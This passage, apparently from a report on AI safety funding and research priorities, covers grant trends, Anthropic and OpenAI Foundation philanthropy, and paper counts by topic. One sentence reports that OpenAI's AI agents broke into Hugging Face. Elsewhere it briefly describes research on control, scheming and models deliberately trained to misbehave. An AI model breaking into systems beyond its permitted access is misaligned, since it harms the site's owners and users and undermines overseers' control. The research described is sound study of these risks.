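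The decline in the other grants caused more concern. Technical funding excluding evaluations fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and was projected to fall to $10.8 million in 2024, 83% below its 2022 level. The author also complained that most of the money went to "investment", meaning training, forecasting and measurement, and little went to work that directly makes systems safer. The author feared that the field would know exactly when dangerous systems had arrived but have no way to stop them.

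The size of the fall is uncertain because the 2024 figure is a projection from part of a year. The published numbers imply about $9 million of actual grants outside evaluations over ten months, which becomes $10.8 million if grants continue at the same rate for twelve. But large grants don't arrive at a steady rate. One $20 million grant in November would have reduced the fall from 83% to 50%.

Grant names are also a poor guide to content. A grant to build a test for whether interpretability tools work could reasonably go under either heading, and with only $9 million outside evaluations, moving one $3 million grant would change that non-evaluation total by a third. The author says the labels contain errors. The analysis also counts the whole of each grant in the year it was awarded, so a laboratory that received three years' money in 2022 would be missing from the 2023 and 2024 totals while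 its staff were still working.

The complaint about "investment" is less convincing than the numbers it is based on. Evaluations can lead directly to action if a company or government has agreed to act on the results, and a training programme may produce people who later do the direct work.

Still, the decline was probably real. Open Philanthropy later said it had been slow on technical safety, which fits a real decline much better than a spreadsheet error. The 68% fairly clearly came about because the funder asked for benchmarks and got them. Researchers may have agreed that benchmarks mattered, but the funding didn't depend on their agreement.

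### What followed

The slump ended in 2025, when Open Philanthropy issued a broad call for technical safety proposals and increased its spending in the area. If the 2022–24 trend had continued, spending would have fallen to almost nothing by 2026.

Coefficient Giving made a single technical grant worth more than two and a half times the whole 2022 figure. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent, will get a base of $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. It plans to use AI systems to speed up mathematical work on alignment, and to run small and medium-scale experiments. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the organisation to June 2026 and the announcement to July, and quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger,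 calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

The grant adds some variety to the field because Resolution combines theory, a minor item in the 2024 records, with experiments at a scale that few nonprofits could afford. It also puts 16% of Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety budget for 2026 into one organisation that is about a month old. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, though it says many of its best grantees want to avoid relying on a single funder. Resolution hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources later. The grant includes a small budget for Resolution to pass on to outside researchers, which gives them another place to apply for money that still comes from Coefficient Giving.

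Other grants have also been large by 2024 standards. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving also opened *Project Tailwind*, an explicit attempt to fund neglected work by calling for people to found new safety organisations around problems "that no one owns". Its success will depend partly on who decides which problems qualify.

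### New money from OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 a restructuring left it with a large stake in the company, and it promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience". WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the promise had no time frame. In March 2026 the foundation set a target of at least $1 billion within a year. At $1 billion a year, spending the full $25 billion would take 25 years.

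Its giving before then was small. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) identifies two safety grants in that total: $1 million to a safety fund that has since closed and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, nearly all of it to community organisations.

The pace of giving has now changed. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), drawing on a tax filing obtained by the *New York Times*, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion of commitments in the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars. Much of this money is not for safety research. Health is a main priority, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes a programme that gives $50 million to 163 local arts, journalism and support groups.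 Even "AI resilience" covers biological threats and the safety of young users as well as the safety of models. The $250 million in the table is therefore a generous upper estimate of funding for what a researcher would call AI safety.

The company has also put $7.5 million (the £5.6 million above) into the Alignment Project. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI says the money neither creates a new selection process nor influences the existing one. The fund typically gives £50,000 to £1 million per project, in subjects as different as cryptography and cognitive science. If OpenAI keeps its word, it will have no say in which projects its money supports. Outsiders may prefer that arrangement when a company pays for research on its own products.

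### Pledges at Anthropic

The larger sums are at Anthropic, where all seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The value of that pledge has moved with the company's. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion. By November, KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* had it at $112 billion. (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) values the founders' combined stake at nearly $150 billion, which would make the pledge closer to $120 billion.)

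Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with its own shares. Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* reports that more than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, which collects such pledges. The company has about 5,300 employees, so most of the staff money belongs to people who have made no such public pledge.

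Very little of this money can reach a laboratory yet. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that selling restrictions last up to 180 days for most existing holders and up to 365 days for the founders and other large holders. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering. Most of the staff money will be available in spring 2027 at the earliest, and most of the founders' money by November 2027.

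The pledges are also voluntary, and Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the founders can withdraw theirs. The donors may prefer to fund malaria nets or animal welfare, which have long competed with AI safety for money from the same circles. Spear's quotes Ben Morton Wright, a philanthropy consultant, as "not seeing hard evidence of billions being committed".

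If a tenth of the founders' $112 billion went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide $1.12 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving expects to spend in 2026. The effect on concentration would depend on how the founders gave. The effective number of philanthropic funders would rise from 2.7 to 6.2 if each of the seven chose separately, but fall to 1.8, its 2025 level, if all seven followed Coefficient Giving's recommendations.

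Coefficient Giving invites gifts of $250,000 a year or more. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, expects some of the Anthropic money to go to Coefficient Giving, Longview and other advisers. Some people in the field fear that this will lead to conformity.

### Budgets that could fall together

A count of funders also overstates the field's security if their wealth depends on the same companies. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion valuation at the end of 2025 consisted entirely of OpenAI equity and rights to OpenAI shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Anthropic pledges consist of Anthropic shares, whose price has already been unstable. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October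 and were discussing $1.1 to $1.3 trillion a month later.

The shares then went on sale at $83 and closed their first day at $97.17. Dagens PS reports that they had fallen below $83 by the following Tuesday, though Anthropic was still worth a little over $1 trillion. The founders' pledge was worth about $131 billion at the first day's closing price, and the fall reduced its value by at least $19 billion in three trading days. That loss is more than ten times what all the philanthropic funders in the table expect to spend in 2026.

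Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are harder to classify. Forbes India put his personal fortune at about $11 billion and their foundation at about $10 billion more, plus money in other charitable accounts. They moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and that November it was worth an estimated $500 million. That was only about 2% of the combined total, although Anthropic's value has risen a good deal since. Coefficient Giving also has AI and biosecurity investments of its own, and in October 2026 it promised future equity from them to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

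In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are both "pretty leveraged into AI". Chen had asked people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value, say 80%, within two years. One replied with two estimates that are little more than hunches, 10% from the chatbot Claude and a higher guess of their own.

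Suppose four donors each give $100 million a year, and each has a 10% chance of having to cut that by 80%. The expected total is $368 million whether or not their fortunes are linked. If their fortunes are independent, the chance that all four cut at once is one in 10,000. If all four hold shares in the same few companies and so cut together, the chance is one in ten, and grantees with four funders have no more protection than grantees with one.

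Another of Chen's respondents suggested that this may not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. This is plausible if the crash comes from a technical dead end, but share prices can also collapse because of debt, competition or a change in government policy while the models keep improving. The money would then disappear while the work was still urgent. Foundations can limit the effect on their grants by selling some shares early or spending from reserves, and public funds such as the Alignment Project depend less directly on share prices. Money already paid is safer still, unless the donor obtained it dishonestly, as did Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

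### What grant records leave out

Grant lists contain only the applications that succeeded. thezvi (2025), who has judged applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021 but had more good ones than he could support by 2025. The list of the fund's 89 grants for 2025 doesn't show how many good applicants were turned away. He also had no time to investigate every promising application and relied heavily on rules of thumb. An unfunded project may therefore be one that nobody read closely, so a refusal is weaker evidence against it than other donors might assume.

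The table also leaves out private gifts. Its $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 includes only grants the funder has made public, and the funder gave around $1 billion to all causes that year. If it also gave $100 million privately to AI safety, its share of the total would rise from 72% to 76%. The table's total of $554 million for 2025 may be too low for other reasons. Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, before the increases of 2025. Donors who give through advisers or charitable accounts may account for some of the difference.

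Company safety budgets could be larger than all of these grants combined, and counting them would change estimates of what gets studied as well as who pays. If a company's safety team moved 50 people from interpretability to red-teaming, the change would not appear in a grant database because no grant was involved.

The records are least informative about who chose the topic. The funder named the subject in its call for the 2024 benchmark grants, but the list of grants doesn't distinguish researchers who had always wanted to build benchmarks from those who switched for the money. It is harder to tell who chose the topic of Resolution's grant. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and the announcement came in the second week of July, so the talks probably began by late May, before the organisation existed in its present form. Its founders may have arrived with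 a complete plan that Coefficient Giving agreed to fund, or the two sides may equally have worked out the plan together. To tell which happened, an analyst would need the first draft of the proposal and the messages that followed it.

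## Publication and staffing records: which questions get studied

Grant lists leave out the work that AI companies pay for themselves. Some of that work appears at academic conferences, alongside papers from universities and nonprofits, so paper counts cover more of the field than grant counts. But the counts of safety papers do not list each paper's funders, so any link to donors has to come from comparing paper counts with grant lists.

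### Three topics at ten conferences

The most recent count is from November 2026. Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 abstracts from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used language models to sort them in two stages. The first stage kept any paper that might concern safety or ethics, including doubtful cases. In the second, a model with much longer instructions reread those papers, dropped the ones where safety or ethics was only a side note, and assigned each remaining paper one main topic. This left 2,182 safety papers.

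| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations (theory) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | 0.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
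| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Six other topics | 62 | 2.8% |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the papers. Scheming, dangerous capabilities, biorisk and control (keeping a system safe even if it is working against its developers) account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Yet these topics feature most in the public case for AI safety.

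The 19 topics have an HHI of 0.204 and an effective number of 4.9. Interpretability contributes 60% of the index. Silva and Oduro also sort the topics into seven broader groups, which have an HHI of 0.242 and an effective number of 4.1.

The same models also sorted 4,226 AI ethics papers from the same conferences, which allows a comparison with safety. Ethics is less concentrated than safety by narrow topic, with an effective number of 7.3 out of 20, but more concentrated by broad group, with 3.7 out of seven. Which field is more concentrated therefore depends on which classification an analyst uses, even though the same people created both.

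Interpretability also leads partly because of the rules for sorting papers. A paper that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason counts as safety, even if the model is a toy and the paper was written without any thought of dangerous AI. Work on making an image classifier more robust does not count. Interpretability is also treated as a single topic, while evaluations are spread over several. Splitting interpretability into equal halves would raise the effective number from 4.9 to 7.0.

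AI safety research looks more varied under a wider definition. Of the papers in both collections that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety, Silva and Oduro classified 31% as reliability (such as robustness and uncertainty) and 32% as general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller labeled 344 papers in the matched set as explainability, which is 15% of the papers there that they labeled as safety or explainability. That is less than half of interpretability's share in the narrow count, although the matched set lacks the 2025 papers from two of the biggest conferences.

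### Are there really only 28 papers on the worst dangers?

When Silva and Oduro repeated their sorting with a second language model, the two models put 85% of papers in the same broad group, which is good enough for the large topics. This check pooled safety with ethics and did not cover the 19 narrow topics. One of the researchers then read the 124 papers where the models disagreed on something important, and agreed with the original labels in 96 of 131 cases. On whether a paper belonged in the study, the researcher agreed with the second model in 18 of 30 cases, all of them papers that the original model had wrongly kept. The later stage is partly meant to remove such papers. One person checking their own study is a fairly weak test, and reading only the disagreements can't reveal mistakes that both models made.

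The count of 28 is much more sensitive to how papers are classified than the count of 761. Each paper counts only under its main topic, so a paper on looking inside a model for signs of deception may well count as interpretability. Moving 28 papers from interpretability to scheming would double the total for the four dangers and barely change interpretability's share.

The count also excludes workshops and the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a researcher would send a new test for dangerous capabilities. This may help explain why evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical grant money in the first ten months of 2024, while evaluations and auditing make up only 5% of the conference papers. Many of the tests that those grants paid for would have appeared in places the count leaves out, or after the period it covers.

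Even if the true count were five times as high, the four dangers would account for 140 papers, about 6% of the total. These conferences probably do neglect the four dangers, but the extent is uncertain, and the neglect is weak evidence about work that companies and government institutes do not publish.

### How the mix changed

The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. More than half of the papers in the table are from 2025.

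Interpretability and monitoring together fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Robustness, red-teaming, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations together rose from 18% to 60%. Theory fell from 18% to under 1%, and Silva and Oduro say it has almost disappeared.

The 2020 percentages are based on 34 papers, however, so it helps to look at the counts. Theory had six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, so it stayed about the same size while the other areas grew. Interpretability and monitoring lost share even though they grew from 19 papers to more than 400. This looks like clustering without much convergence, since nothing in the counts suggests that theorists left theory to study attacks on chatbots. Most of the growth must have come from people who had written few or no safety papers in 2020.

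Safety researchers at these conferences have moved from one dominant group to several large ones, so the field has not simply become more concentrated. The effective number of broad groups was below 3 in 2020, compared with 4.1 for all six years together.

Philanthropy seems unlikely to be the main driver of this growth. Safety papers increased eightfold between 2023 and 2025, while Open Philanthropy's technical grants, excluding those for evaluations, had been falling since 2022. Papers lag behind grants by a year or two, so the 2022 money could have helped produce the papers of 2024, but it does not easily explain why their number more than doubled again in 2025. The spread of chatbots is a more plausible explanation. Papers with a language-model keyword roughly quadrupled over the same two years at the five AI conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied. Safety papers grew about twice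 as fast, so other causes may also have contributed, including company hiring and donors' earlier spending on training.

### The argument that the count was built to test

Silva and Oduro argue that AI cannot be safe while anti-Blackness goes unaddressed, though they did not set out to measure research agendas. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he stood for all of humanity. In their view, the usual definition of AI safety does something similar, because under it some people's injuries count as catastrophe and others' merely as bias.

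The researchers wrote down in advance what they expected to find and what would prove them wrong. For example, if safety research were taking racial harm seriously, papers about race should have become more common at the mainstream conferences as safety research grew there, but they did not. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. Of the 254 papers in either field with a real focus on race, three describe racial harm in the language of safety.

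They concede that they find little work on social bias in safety partly because their own rules classify most of it as ethics. They therefore rely on measures that don't depend on the label, such as the words each abstract uses for the harm. Their best evidence is a handful of papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English. Although these are safety tools, the researchers framed and published the work as ethics.

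This evidence shows a kind of concentration that no index of topics would detect. Papers could be spread evenly over all 19 topics, giving the maximum effective number of 19, and still leave out the same people in every topic. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, a share that barely changed while the field grew more than thirtyfold. These findings don't prove that safety researchers ought to study race, which is a question about values and priorities.

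Silva and Oduro are less convincing when they argue that the safety frameworks published by AI companies determine which tests get built, and that the tests then shape what researchers can fund and publish. Those frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If they steered conference research, there should be many papers on these subjects, but Silva and Oduro found hardly any. Either the frameworks have little influence on academics, or the work they inspire appears outside conferences.

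### What three companies published up to 2024

In an older study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They took papers from the companies' websites and from a preprint server, where they included only papers with a safety term in the title and a first author at one of the companies.

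The papers were sorted into 11 categories. Human feedback, which covers both everyday alignment training and research on scalable oversight, had 31 papers. Interpretability had 19, robustness 10, and safety evaluations 9. Multi-agent safety and control had none. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, is 0.239, equivalent to 4.2 equally sized categories.

The count here can be zero even when people did the work. DeepMind had a team on game theory and multi-agent systems, and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems. The study left those papers out for mundane reasons, such as a first author who worked elsewhere or a title with none of the right keywords. An earlier version also omitted relevant papers because of a coding error, which the researchers corrected.

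Delaney and colleagues then asked how much each kind of research helps a company's reputation, its readiness for regulation and the usefulness of its product. Human feedback does well on all three, because a chatbot trained on people's ratings offends fewer users, is less likely to produce illegal content and follows requests better. They expect companies to favour the quick techniques within this category over slower ideas such as debate between AI systems, so the category's total can be high even if some of the research within it is neglected.

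By contrast, companies have reasons to avoid research on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to test remedies on them. A company that demonstrates deception in its own model may alarm customers and invite regulation. It may also weaken its position in court, because it can no longer claim that it didn't know. Companies also have little reason to work on multi-agent safety, because when several companies' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to establish whose fault it was.

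Incentives don't fully explain which questions companies study. Anthropic researchers pioneered work on model organisms despite the drawbacks. Anthropic also produced 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues wonder whether that reflects the company's history and values more than any commercial motive. Because the sample includes only three companies, one company's preferences can look like a trend.

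They concluded that model organisms, multi-agent safety and "safety by design" would probably progress slowly without outside money. Safety by design means building systems on principles that make them safe from the start, and includes mathematical proofs of safety and agent foundations. ARIA, a British government agency, had already put £59 million into one such approach, AI with formal guarantees.

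A gap is not necessarily an opportunity, though, and Delaney and colleagues say they did not judge how promising each approach is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, was long one of the main supporters of agent foundations, but moved away from it after growing pessimistic that it would produce results in time. The institute left this neglected area because of its own reading of the evidence, so donor influence is not needed to explain the move.

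They also describe a case where funders should deliberately pay for overlapping work. A company that writes its own safety tests has a reason to write easy ones, so other people should work on evaluations too, however much the companies are already doing, to provide a check on the companies' tests.

### Do companies and universities share out the work?

The two sets of categories don't match exactly, but grouping them gives a rough comparison of the company papers with the conference papers.

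| Subject | Three companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | Ten conferences, 2020–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training and scalable oversight | 39% | 23% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 35% |
| Robustness, red-teaming and safeguards | 13% | 31% |
| Evaluations and auditing | 11% | 5% |
| Everything else | 14% | 6% |

Adding up the smaller figure in each row gives an overlap of about 71%, where 0% would mean the two groups studied entirely different things and 100% would mean they had identical priorities. Without the last row, where the two groups may be doing quite different things, the overlap is about 65%. At this level of detail, companies and academics mostly work on the same large subjects, with some difference in emphasis. Some company papers also appear at the conferences, which makes the groups look more alike than they are, but the different dates may make them look less alike.

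Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the two groups more directly. They took papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and identified 1,178 on safety and reliability, defined broadly enough to include bias, privacy and policy. They divided credit for each paper equally among its authors, so if two of four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. On this basis the universities wrote 438 safety papers, about an eighth of their generative AI papers, and the companies wrote 255, about a sixth of theirs.

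The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on bias came almost entirely from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers, not just the safety ones, for keywords on subjects that matter once a product is in use. Their counts give the following rates.

| Subject | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
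|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 8 | 16 |

Misinformation made up about a third as large a share of company papers as of university papers, and hallucinations twice as large a share. Delaney and colleagues' analysis would predict this, because a model that makes things up is a worse product, while misinformation mostly harms people who aren't customers. The numbers are small (24 company papers on errors and eight on misinformation), and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. Still, companies and universities seem to study different problems under the same headings, and commercial interest explains a good part of the difference.

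Strauss and colleagues blame ideology as well as money, saying that a philosophy centred on human extinction shaped research at the companies and then spread to universities. Alignment research does have roots in that philosophy. But if the philosophy still governed what people study, there would probably be more than 28 conference papers on the dangers most central to it. Everyday alignment training may have begun as a response to extinction risk and continued because it helps companies sell chatbots.

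Companies may also shape what universities study without funding them, because a few famous company papers could draw academics to the same questions. Grant records would not show this influence. Companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for universities' papers. The real gap is probably wider, because the data omit OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters.

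Strauss and colleagues found little co-authorship between the two groups, though it is one way they could coordinate. Researchers who change jobs can also take an agenda with them. When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, its co-leader Jan Leike moved to Anthropic and said he would continue his work on using AI to help with safety research. Someone counting agendas by company would have seen one end at OpenAI and another grow at Anthropic.

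### Separate circles

If safety and ethics researchers rarely work together, they may solve the same problem twice under different names. Roytburg and Miller identify two likely overlaps. Safety researchers study interpretability and ethicists study transparency, both to understand how opaque models work. Scalable oversight and accountability both concern how people can reliably supervise a machine.

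Their study of co-authorship covers 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. They labelled papers by counting keywords from a safety list and an ethics list, then labelled authors by their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were between people with the same label. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 17% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

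The separation is real but not enormous. By the same labels, 51% of these authors are "mixed", meaning their papers contain keywords from both lists. A single stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed, so this figure somewhat overstates how many people work in both fields. Still, it doesn't fit easily with the idea that the two communities are completely separate.

Contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people, but most of that dependence would appear in any network where some researchers have far more co-authors than others. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two camps, and many of those paths vanish if these authors are removed. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the top 1% still lie on 53% of the paths.

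For a donor worried about duplication, the separation between the safety and ethics camps matters more than the fragile links between them. This separation is a reason to search the ethics literature before funding a safety project on a neighbouring question. It can't show how often work has been duplicated, because researchers who never write together may still read each other's papers.

### Work that never becomes a paper

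Companies have good reasons to keep some safety research private. Delaney and colleagues note that a paper on defending a model may help people who want to attack it, so robustness is probably less neglected than it appears from published papers. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, which gives a company reason to hide the method from competitors. Some research also goes unpublished because the researchers don't want to spend the effort on writing a paper.

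The share of research kept private may be growing. Strauss and colleagues found that publications on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind, and they suspect that competition and a shift towards products were responsible. But several universities, which have no chatbots to protect from competitors, also published less, and gaps in the data could account for some of the fall.

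Other work is public but in a form that some counts leave out. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports in which companies describe their tests of a new model. None of the counts include posts on research forums unless they later become papers. The three companies alone published nine papers on safety evaluations in two and a half years, mostly on websites and preprint servers. That is nearly as many as the 11 papers on dangerous capabilities that ten conferences published in six years.

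Staff numbers would avoid some of these problems because they include people who publish nothing, but the estimates are rough. Arb Research estimates that everyday alignment work employs the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff. Alignment training accounts for 398 conference papers, or 18% of the field's total. If it had the same share of the field's staff, the whole field would have about 2,750 people. If the field is smaller than that, papers understate how much effort goes into tuning chatbots, and the true distribution leans further towards what companies find useful. This comparison assumes that Arb's category and the conference topic cover the same work, which is only roughly true.

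Control is at the other extreme, with two conference papers in six years. Redwood Research, the nonprofit best known for it, runs on a $36 million grant. Judging by grants, control is one of the better-funded ideas in the field, though its paper count alone would make it look abandoned.

Nonprofits are the hardest group to place because the conference count mixes their papers with everyone else's and the two studies of companies leave them out. The grant records suggest that some nonprofits work on questions that companies avoid, but others build evaluations and study interpretability like everyone else. Silva and Oduro plan to release their labels for individual papers once a conference or journal accepts their study. An analyst could then add each author's employer and the funders named in the acknowledgements, and test whether groups with the same donor resemble each other more than groups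 with different donors.

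## Interviews, surveys and insider accounts

A list of papers and their funders could show that groups with the same donor study similar things, but not why. The people who chose the questions know more about the reasons, and many have discussed them in interviews, surveys and blog posts. Their accounts may be biased, because they have grants to protect, friends in the field and a wish to believe that they think for themselves.

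### A community with its own schools and forums

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how the AI safety community sustains itself. It traces the community's ideas to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar), longtermism (which gives great weight to future generations) and the study of threats to human survival. It also examines four ways the community develops and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

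One account begins with a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (a 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI), follows AI safety forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Grant records would not mention her, but if she later applies for a grant, she will already have firm ideas about which questions matter, and the reviewer may have learned those ideas in the same places.

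The study describes one community in depth and leaves out parallel ones, such as AI ethics, so it can't show that AI safety is unusually inward-looking. Most scientific fields have their own jargon, career paths and famous books. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reads the study as a warning about monoculture, because the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge them. This would help outsiders find errors, but it would do less to broaden the choice of research questions, since a whole field can publish its materials and still study the same thing.

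Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, which freed them from academia's baggage and perhaps cost them some of its strengths. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so this is a publication inside the ecosystem writing about the ecosystem.)

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff use existing literature to explain how the ecosystem came about, and say that interviews still need to be done. In their account, the first organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came before there were university courses, degrees or an established record of success in the subject. Funders had to back people without the usual signs of credibility, and they paid for online courses, forums and training programmes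 to produce more such signs. This makes it likely that funders relied on people they knew.

Those ties did not make everyone agree. Around 2015, researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky came to represent a different view from MIRI's. They expected AI to improve gradually, thought the technical problems were less hopeless, and favoured experiments on real systems. Some prominent people from MIRI's circle joined them. The old circle's vocabulary, including "alignment" and "corrigibility" (a system's willingness to accept correction), remained in use. Social ties therefore seem to have spread terms for describing the problem more reliably than they spread approaches to solving it.

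Funding may have helped the newer view prevail. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, which had granted $330 million to the field by 2023, and Campos and Schiff write that this let the organisation express its strategic preferences through many channels. But in the same years, language models that researchers could experiment on became available. That would have favoured experimental work regardless of who funded it, so the history alone is not enough to separate the two causes.

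Effective altruists are taught, more explicitly than people in most fields, to judge a grant by what would have happened without it. This habit ought to reduce clustering. In Campos and Schiff's example, if ten other teams are following the same direction as Alice, her impact may be small, because one of them would probably have found her results anyway. But Alice can use this argument only if she knows about the other teams, and even then she may reject it because she thinks they are all going about the work badly.

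### What experts say the field should study

In 2024 the research nonprofit FAR AI published *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on 17 interviews from March 2023 to February 2024. The interviewer asked how human-level AI might arrive, how it could cause a catastrophe, which research would reduce the risk most, and what mistakes the field had made. The interviewees were most excited about interpretability, evaluations that test a model from the outside, and governance research.

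Two of those three became or remained very large. Evaluations received most of Open Philanthropy's technical grant money in 2024, and interpretability has more conference papers than any other safety topic. Stated priorities and actual research matched fairly well, but this may only mean that people are excited by the work they already do.

The sample was not random, because the interviewer looked for senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds whom he could easily reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, though many interviewees criticised it. Everyone approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The interviewer also warns that the number of people who raised a view does not show how many agreed with it, since he did not ask everyone about every view.

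Seventeen experts may also provide much less information than 17 independent opinions would. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, the average of n opinions is only as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For example, with a made-up correlation of 0.3, the 17 opinions are equivalent to 17/5.8, or about three, independent ones. The errors of people who read the same forums and eat lunch together could easily be that correlated.

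Some interviewees evidently worried about this themselves. The mistakes they named most often included being insular, doing too little independent thinking, relying too much on theoretical argument, supporting the leading AI companies, and ignoring policy for too long. The interviewer found the field more divided than outsiders might expect. For example, seven people thought the first human-level AI would broadly resemble today's language models, while four leaned towards something quite different. Researchers can evidently disagree on such questions and still study the same few topics.

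In a 2025 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, 53 specialists rated 105 research areas for importance and tractability (how much progress extra work could bring). Tests for dangerous capabilities and deception ranked near the top, as did problems that arise when several AI agents interact. At the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and multi-agent safety together account for 44 of 2,182 safety papers, or 2%.

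This looks like a large mismatch between what experts recommend and what researchers do. Part of it arises because the conference count leaves out benchmark tracks and most company reports. Part of it is also to be expected in a sensible survey, since specialists judging where more work would help most should favour areas that have had little. The mismatch would be more worrying if the same areas still ranked near the top, and still had too few papers, several years later.

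Philanthropy doesn't explain the popular topics very well either. *A genealogy of AI safety* compares grants with scientific attention and finds that interpretability gets about 37 times the attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. The exact multiple is unreliable because companies fund much interpretability research without making grants. Still, such small grants seem unlikely to have drawn so many people into the subject. In governance, funding outpaced publications.

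### The argument that researchers follow the light

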